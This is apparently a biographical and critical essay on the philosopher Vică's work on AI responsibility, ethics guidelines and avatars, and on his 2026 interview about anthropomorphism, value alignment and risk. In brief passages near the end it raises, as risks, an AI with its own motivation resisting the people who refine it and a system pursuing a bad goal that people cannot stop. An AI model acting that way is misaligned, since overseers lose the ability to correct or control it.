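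Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would bypass the conditions. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can confer, in whole or in part, when this is useful. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then did harm, a court could seize its funds or shut down its software without having to decide whether it was conscious.

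This is a good answer to the question of who pays. But the scan reader has a manufacturer and a hospital behind it, and personhood could do damage in its case. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for companies to escape responsibility for what they build. The 2021 paper cites similar fears that legal personhood would give firms scapegoats.

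A deeper disagreement concerns moral personhood. The Bucharest group could accept legal duties for an ownerless agent and still deny that it was morally responsible, but Leibo and colleagues regard moral personhood, too, as a status that communities confer. The prize-winning paper is closer to this view than its conclusion suggests. It describes responsibility as relational and dependent on a moral community's standards at a given time. If so, its authors need to explain why a community could not change those standards to include machines.

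### Ethics guidelines as diplomacy

Governments and companies have produced many sets of principles for ethical AI, even if such rules cannot settle who is responsible. One count that Vică and his co-authors cite found 84. The usual explanation is "ethics washing", in which companies advertise their principles to avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge against the European Commission's guidelines, whose expert group had 52 members, only four of them ethicists.

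In *The emperor is naked*, Vică, Voinea and Uszkai (2021) think the charge puts too little blame on governments. They call it "moral diplomacy" when companies, states or international organisations use moral language to advance technologies that serve their economic or political interests. The resulting documents need committees to interpret them, and the three call these committees "moral bureaucracies".

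Their evidence comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, whose member states met online in April 2021 to negotiate a recommendation on the ethics of AI. One of the three philosophers, unnamed in the paper, took part as an expert. The draft had 141 articles and had already drawn almost a thousand pages of comments.

Vică and colleagues judge the talks by Jürgen Habermas's standards for an ideal discussion. Participants should use words in the same sense, rule out no relevant argument, give more weight to the strength of arguments than to rhetoric, sincerely look for the best argument, and exclude nobody. The talks largely met only the last standard, though some states were absent or had only observers. Delegates argued for nearly a whole day over an article saying that values sometimes conflict and require trade-offs. Some wanted human rights law to be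 the only basis of the text, while others wanted ethics to cover what the law does not. The draft did not mention the power relations around AI.

The diplomats' conduct is hardly surprising, because they have to find wording that governments with opposed interests will sign. A philosophical discussion would not produce such wording. Faulting them for missing Habermas's ideal comes close to the mistake that the prize-winning paper warns against, which is rejecting an available solution because it is imperfect. The evidence is also limited to one five-day session, in which one of the critics took part. *Ethics of AI*, a collection from the Romanian National Commission for UNESCO to which Constantinescu contributed, is more favorable and calls the adoption of the recommendation an important step.

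The critics are more convincing about what such texts can achieve. A non-binding call for fairness would not have uncovered the misleading pattern in the scans. Vică told the University of Bucharest in 2023 that codes of ethics are supporting texts that cannot work miracles, and that the real work is morally educating the people who decide what to delegate to machines. The 2021 paper on virtue gives rules a larger role. It supports technical standards, such as those of the engineers' association IEEE, and says that some may become law.

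*The emperor is naked* ends by discussing the compromises ethicists face. An ethicist who works for Google may have to tolerate some intrusion on privacy to reduce bias, and one who negotiates for a government may have to bargain over human rights. The paper leaves open how much compromise is too much. Vică took on such a role two years later, when he joined the Romanian government's ethics council.

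### Avatars

As CoMoRe ended, the four planned a new project, which became avataResponsibility. The European Research Council is funding it with 1.5 million euros from 2024 to 2028. Constantinescu leads the project, Vică has been a researcher on it since 2024, and Uszkai (2026) lists a postdoctoral post there.

According to *Moral responsibility in emergent avatar communities*, the European Union's official description on CORDIS, the project is about how the use of avatars affects the way people hold one another responsible. An AI avatar is an interactive representation of an individual person that runs on generative AI. It may appear on a screen or as a robot. The researchers want to find out whether avatars increase or reduce the responsibility of the people and organisations that use them, and when praise or blame is justified.

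The radiologist might, for instance, have an avatar that answers patients' questions at night in her voice. If it wrongly told a patient that there was no need to come back, the patient would trust the advice because it seemed to come from the radiologist, even though she had not given it or even known of the conversation. If an ordinary program made the error, she could say it was not hers, but that is harder when the machine represents her with her consent.

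The project holds a workshop every year. The first, announced on PhilEvents for 2024 as *Where no proxy has gone before*, dealt with the limits of current ideas of responsibility, and the second with avatars that run on large language models. The project's publications include a 2025 article in which Constantinescu asks whether AI avatars open new responsibility gaps, and a conference paper she wrote with Uszkai and three others on whether avatars have agency and moral responsibility. Constantinescu's publication list, which runs to December 2025, includes no paper on avatars co-written with Vică.

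## Public offices and public statements on AI, 2020 to 2026

Vică held several public and administrative posts in the 2020s alongside his research. His University of Bucharest biography covers the government council, and his ICUB profile covers the institute and CHANGER.

| Post | Dates | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Member, Scientific and Ethics Council on Artificial Intelligence | Since 2023 | Deals with the science and ethics of AI for Romania's Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digitalization |
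| Vice-rector, University of Bucharest | In office in November 2024, no longer by spring 2026 | Vice-rectors sit on the Administrative Council, which approves the budget and endorses new degree programmes and foreign partnerships |
| Coordinator, Humanities Division of ICUB | Since 1 October 2025 | ICUB, the university's research institute, offers fellowships and organises an annual research conference |
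| Romanian coordinator, CHANGER | Current | This EU-funded project deals with the problems facing research ethics committees, which review the ethics of planned studies |

His biography mentions the government council without crediting him with any of its documents.

His time as vice-rector is harder to date. The University of Bucharest called him vice-rector for internationalisation and public relations in its account of a panel he moderated on 29 November 2024. Tribuna Învățământului's *Prof. univ. dr. Marian Preda, reales rector al Universității din București* (2023) reports that Marian Preda was re-elected rector on 6 December 2023. Vică probably took office after that vote, because his posts at the CCEA and the master's programme ended that year. When he travelled to Vienna with Preda in November 2025, the university introduced him only as head of humanities at ICUB. By the spring of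 2026, the university's *Administrative Council* page listed Mugur Dan Zlotea as in charge of international and public relations and did not include Vică among the eight vice-rectors, so the title "Vice-Rector" on his biography is out of date. He most likely left the post around October 2025, when he took over at ICUB.

### Who is behind the robots

During the pandemic, Ghețe asked Vică what he would tell someone who feared that robots would get out of control, enslave people or replace them. He answered that the fear was irrational, "but not if you are targeted by war drones". He thought the passion for new gadgets was just as irrational. He said that people who look at the robot fail to see the economic and political interests behind it. He was more concerned about the promise of a world without work, which he thought could become a dangerous utopia if nobody asked what people would do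 all day and how they would share resources. He was open to a basic income for artists, paid for by higher taxes on art sales.

He reasoned the same way about human enhancement. In his view, people who change the law to give enhanced citizens a higher status might enslave the world, but pills that sharpen the mind will not.

Asking who profits helps explain a drone strike or a round of layoffs, but it helps less with a failure that nobody wants. An owner with the best intentions may still build a system that does something unexpected and is hard to stop. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, describes this kind of danger in a remark that opens Revista Cariere's *De la teorie la Premiul Nobel*. He points out that people have no experience of living with things more intelligent than themselves, and worries that such things might get out of control. The political and technical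 dangers can also make each other worse, since a company racing its competitors has less time for testing.

In 2022, Vică wrote the foreword to *Societatea digitală* ("The Digital Society"), a book by Răzvan Rughiniș, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Bucharest who had taken the master's programme in applied ethics. The book (Rughiniș, 2022) begins with a man in Chicago who gave a young acquaintance a lift one evening in 2020. A stranger in another car shot the passenger, who later died. Police arrested the driver for murder, mainly because an AI gunfire-detection system had picked up a noise that investigators interpreted as a shot from inside his car. He spent 11 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

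In the foreword, Vică repeats his view from 2020 that platforms now do the work of institutions. But he argues that platforms depend on the political and social institutions around them, so a society can use those institutions to steer the platforms. He calls this position social constructivism and contrasts it with determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. He also distrusts talk of a digital "revolution", a word he thinks technology companies and states from China to the United States have taken over to promise salvation through progress. He supports Rughiniș's proposal for a European model that puts respect for persons, their autonomy and non-discrimination ahead of surveillance for profit.

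Vică adds that data can reveal more about people than they could learn by introspection and still miss what they really want. He also complains that the algorithms are opaque even to specialists, while the companies and states that control them can see almost everything about users. The opacity of the algorithms and the exposure of users are separate problems. A law can make a company disclose what it collects, and can forbid prosecutors to base a murder case on a model that engineers cannot analyse, but it cannot make the engineers understand that model.

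In 2023, Bucharest University Press published Vică's book *Civilizație algoritmică și viața în lumea digitală* ("Algorithmic Civilization and Life in the Digital World"). He has also written for general readers in *Dilema veche*. In a column on justice, sex and robots, he predicts that "these little robots" will change the rules of the game. In another, he observes that Romanian users have more internet connections and Facebook accounts than toilets and showers at home, and attributes this to the much lower cost of the connections and accounts. Ana Maria Sandu interviewed him for the magazine under the title "The world has taken a science-fictional turn".

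### Why people see a soul in a chatbot

On 8 April 2026, the Romanian news site PressOne published *Sufletul AI-ului* ("The Soul of AI"), a long interview with Vică about AI. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI prompted the interview, as did reports of AI agents talking to one another on a network called Moltbook. PressOne introduced him as coordinator of the applied ethics master's programme, a post he had held until 2023.

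His main warning is about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that lack them, which he considers the greatest risk at present. He says that when people find an agent's behaviour hard to interpret, they fall back on the model they know best, the human mind. Chatbots make this easy because they speak fluently, hold a conversation and give answers that look intentional. Loneliness contributes too, as people who want company meet a program that simulates empathy well and mistake a one-sided attachment for a human relationship. Vică thinks this leads to excessive trust and misplaced responsibility, and in some cases to delusions and psychosis. He recalls that Descartes thought clockwork figures in the street might fool him but expected their poor command of language to reveal them as machines, a hope Vică says people no longer have.

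This explains why people would believe in a chatbot's inner life even if it had none. But a belief can have a bad origin and still be true, so Vică needs other arguments to show that chatbots have no inner life. He says that AI systems are refined statistical predictors. That describes how they work, but describing the brain as cells passing on electrical signals would not show that people feel nothing. He also says that AI systems have no body.

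The argument about the body also comes from Descartes, who wrote in the sixth of his *Meditations* that he and his body formed a single whole. Vică adds that even a committed dualist cannot conceive of a soul without a body, but Descartes does so in the same Meditation, where he concludes that he is distinct from his body and can exist without it. Vică is not a dualist. He says that humans have no souls either, and that it is debatable whether the mind is more than a by-product of a brain in a body in the world.

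Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness requires a living body or only the right way of processing information, and anyone who takes the second view seriously has to treat AI consciousness as an open question. The headline of ZIUAnews' *Filosoful din cadrul departamentului de IA al Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes a philosopher at Google DeepMind who sees a "deep mystery" in what AI actually is. Vică also leaves some room for doubt. He says that taking AI to its limits would mean replacing silicon with organoids, which are lab-grown tissues, and giving the system a body, not necessarily an organic one, that the outside world can affect. He asks whether people want to go that far.

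His practical warning applies whether or not chatbots are conscious, because a lonely person can trust one too much in either case. But if a future system were conscious, people who had learned to dismiss every sign of consciousness would make a different and perhaps crueller mistake.

### Can a company teach a machine to be good?

PressOne then asked who should decide the values of an AI. Vică replied that putting values into a system does not motivate it to act on them, just as people can take endless courses in ethics or religion without changing their attitudes. He said values come partly from evolution and partly from practice. He accepts that design and training can make an AI work well with people, but he does not believe they give it a conscience or even the beginnings of reflection. He thinks real alignment of values is possible only between people who share a world and a purpose,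 and who can therefore trust one another.

He nevertheless considers the problem partly solvable, both the technical question of how to instil values and the moral question of which ones to choose. More data would not solve the technical part. In his view it would take two things:

- The model needs a way of evaluating and motivating its own actions. This should be somewhat independent, but people should be able to trace and refine it.
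- It also needs contact with the outside world, where values become deeds. In today's models, he says, they are only representations in an abstract geometric space.

Much of this concerns whether a machine can be good, but many safety researchers would settle for one that does what people intend and harms nobody. A model that reliably refuses to help a poisoner is useful even if it does not care about the victim. Vică's doubts matter more for reliability, because a habit without understanding may fail in a case that nobody foresaw, as the scan-reading program did in the hospital. But his first remedy is also risky, because a machine with some motivation of its own might resist the people who try to refine it. That would be a loss of control no matter who owned the machine.

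PressOne also asked him which values he would include and exclude if he were in the position of Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who has worked on the character of its model Claude. He named none. He called her approach a beautiful vision of moral education, but "another illusion". It is a modified version of virtue ethics, and he acknowledges that it puts character before abstract rules, as his joint papers do. He objects that practical wisdom is rare even among people and very hard to engineer. He also sees a contradiction in developers wanting systems that are obedient and helpful, yet also autonomous, able to correct their own values and choose rightly. He says that only free people who have known different ways of living develop a harmonious character.

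These demands conflict less than he suggests. A hospital expects a young doctor both to follow its protocols and to use her judgement, and few people find that illogical. But she can refuse an order or resign, and she had a life before the hospital hired her. Claude had no such earlier life, and this is the stronger part of his objection.

Vică still finds Claude superior at work, neither flattering nor falsely empathetic, so that its relationship with the user stays "somehow professional". By his own reasoning, a chatbot that does not feign empathy gives people less reason to imagine it as a friend. Askell's work may therefore reduce the risk that worries him most, even if it never makes Claude virtuous.

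He similarly concedes that developers have already trained some artificial moral advisors with good results, and that these can correct people and help them see a dilemma more clearly. But they fail to move anyone from the conclusion of an argument to action, which human advisors often fail to do too.

### Orders, ownership and existential risk

Vică thinks responsibility is much clearer in war than elsewhere, because it belongs to the person who gave the order. An AI's decision on the battlefield may be the cause of terrible destruction, but the order is the reason for it. He expects future Nuremberg tribunals to try the leaders of armies, not the drones or the engineers who built them.

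This is convincing when a drone does what its commander wanted. But a commander might order an attack on an ammunition depot, and the drone might misidentify its target and hit a school. The order explains why the drone was flying, but not why it hit the school. A commander who had no way of knowing about the fault would have an excuse under the 2022 test of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap in this case too. Leaving out the engineers is also hard to reconcile with Constantinescu's view that many people and organisations share responsibility for AI.

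He mentions existential risk only in passing and calls it "improbable". He describes it as AI turning into a malevolent general superintelligence, ready to dominate the world and exterminate living species. He gives no argument or estimate, and he does not discuss a pause in AI development. His description leaves out the possibility that a capable system could do great harm without malice, by pursuing a badly chosen goal when people cannot stop it. He comes close to this idea elsewhere in the interview, when he says the most important new problem with AI is an agency that can pursue goals without genuine intentions, responsibility or an intelligence situated in the world.

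Vică worries more about a slower catastrophe, and cites a recent model by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In Vică's summary, AI increases the world's knowledge while individuals become more ignorant, until the whole arrangement collapses within a few generations. This extends the concern in the 2020 paper on cognitive enhancement that access to more information does not make people think better.

Asked about proposals to nationalise AI, Vică said that nationalisation was often a bad idea and that opening the models to everyone, on terms like those of a Creative Commons licence, might be a solution. He calls the making of generative AI the greatest cultural robbery in history, because companies took people's works before anyone had settled rules on consent, attribution and payment. He is a critic of copyright, and his complaint here is that companies are turning a common culture into private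 power. Open release is risky because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The risk may be worth taking if catastrophe is as improbable as he thinks, but it could be very high if Hinton's worry is sound.

Vică told PressOne that nobody can have moral authority over AI, although many volunteer for the role, "from Elon Musk to UNESCO". He belongs to a government ethics council, so he presumably thinks such bodies can be useful without that authority. He tries every AI system he can and has lately been experimenting with open-source models. He relies on a few systems but never trusts them to give the right result, so he lowers his expectations and gets on with his work.
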